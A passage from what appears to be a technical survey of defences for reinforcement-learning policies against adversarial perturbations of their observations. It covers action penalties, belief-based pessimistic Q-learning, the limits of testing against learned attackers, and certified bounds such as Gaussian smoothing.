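Experimenters have repeatedly found that adding the action penalty makes this method more robust. Andam and colleagues offer a new bound on the loss an attack can cause as an explanation. The bound is 2α times the average difference in action, minus a term for the worst-case advantage, which is how much better the policy's own actions are than the attacked ones if the attack continues afterwards. However, this bound is never lower than the simpler one, which is α times the average difference. The attacker can only create that advantage by changing the action, so the subtracted term is at most α times the average difference.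 The case for combining the two methods therefore still depends on experiments.

Andam and colleagues also adjust the penalty's weight automatically. They set a minimum for the worst-case return, raise the weight when the policy's estimated worst-case return is below that minimum, and lower it otherwise. This replaces a search over fixed weights, but the constraint is only as reliable as the estimate.

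### Acting on a belief about the true state

The methods above still respond to an observation as if it were a single state. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, store values for true states and take the action

argmaxₐ min over s in B(o) of Q(s, a).

The policy considers every state that an observation could represent and chooses the action with the best worst-case value. During training, the attacker sends the observation that leads the policy to take the action with the lowest value in the true state. The drawback of the policy's extra caution is that it may guard against a state up to 2ε from the true one.

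This rule does not restore the improvement guarantee. If the three-state policy always moves on, staying once is worth at least 33.3 in every state, while moving on is worth only 33.0 in S₂. A greedy step with this rule therefore switches the policy to always staying, and the guaranteed value from S₁ falls from 33.7 to 0. The rule also cannot find the policy that stays nine times in ten, because it picks a single action.

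Sun and Zheng use the history to narrow the set of possible states. After each action, the program lists every state the process could have reached from the previous set and keeps those consistent with the new observation. If the process is known to start in S₁, the program moves on, which leaves S₂ as the only possible state, and then stays there. It therefore earns 100 even though every report may be false. If nothing is known about the starting state, the reports never narrow the set.

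For large problems, a recurrent network proposes a sample of possible states instead. For games with pixel input, a diffusion model trained on valid screens removes disturbances from the image before it reaches the policy, and this does not require knowing ε. Sun and Zheng report much better results than earlier defences under strong attacks and similar results under weak ones, with about as much training computation as the penalty methods. They leave open how effective an attacker could be by manipulating the belief itself. A full test would need such an attacker, because the best attack on a policy with memory depends on the contents of that memory as well as on the true state.

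### What a score under attack establishes

As with any inexact search for the worst case, a policy's score against a learned attacker is only an upper bound on its worst-case score, apart from sampling error. A low score shows that the policy is vulnerable, but a vulnerable policy can still score well if the attacker is poor. The scores also don't reliably rank policies by their worst case. If two policies score 80 and 60, a better attacker might reduce those scores to 20 and 50, reversing their order.

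Testing a policy against more attackers is less likely to miss a serious weakness, so Andam and colleagues use a large and varied population of attackers that adapt to the policy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) comes with a software library of the main attacks and defences, which makes it easier to run the same tests on each method. But even in a large population, all the attackers can miss the same weakness, and testing against many attackers doesn't establish a limit on how much worse the true worst case could be.

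A lower bound on the total reward under attack requires a proof. The 2020 paper describes two penalised networks trained for Pong, one using gradient search and the other using convex relaxation. Both kept the full score of 21 under attack, but the proof covered every action of the second network and none of the first's. The first network could still be robust, since the computed limits may be loose. According to the paper, certifying the total reward in this way is not feasible for most tasks.

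*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reviews methods that give theoretical guarantees for a policy's performance under such attacks. Gaussian smoothing gives such a guarantee by adding random noise to the observations, so that a small deliberate change makes little difference to what the policy observes. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the policy completes its task 95 per cent of the time with noise but no attack. If the attacker's changes over the whole run have a combined Euclidean length of σ, the standard bound for Gaussian noise guarantees success 74 per cent of the time. At 2σ, the guarantee falls to 36 per cent. An attacker who can change every observation by 0.1σ reaches a combined length of σ after 100 steps and 2σ after 400.
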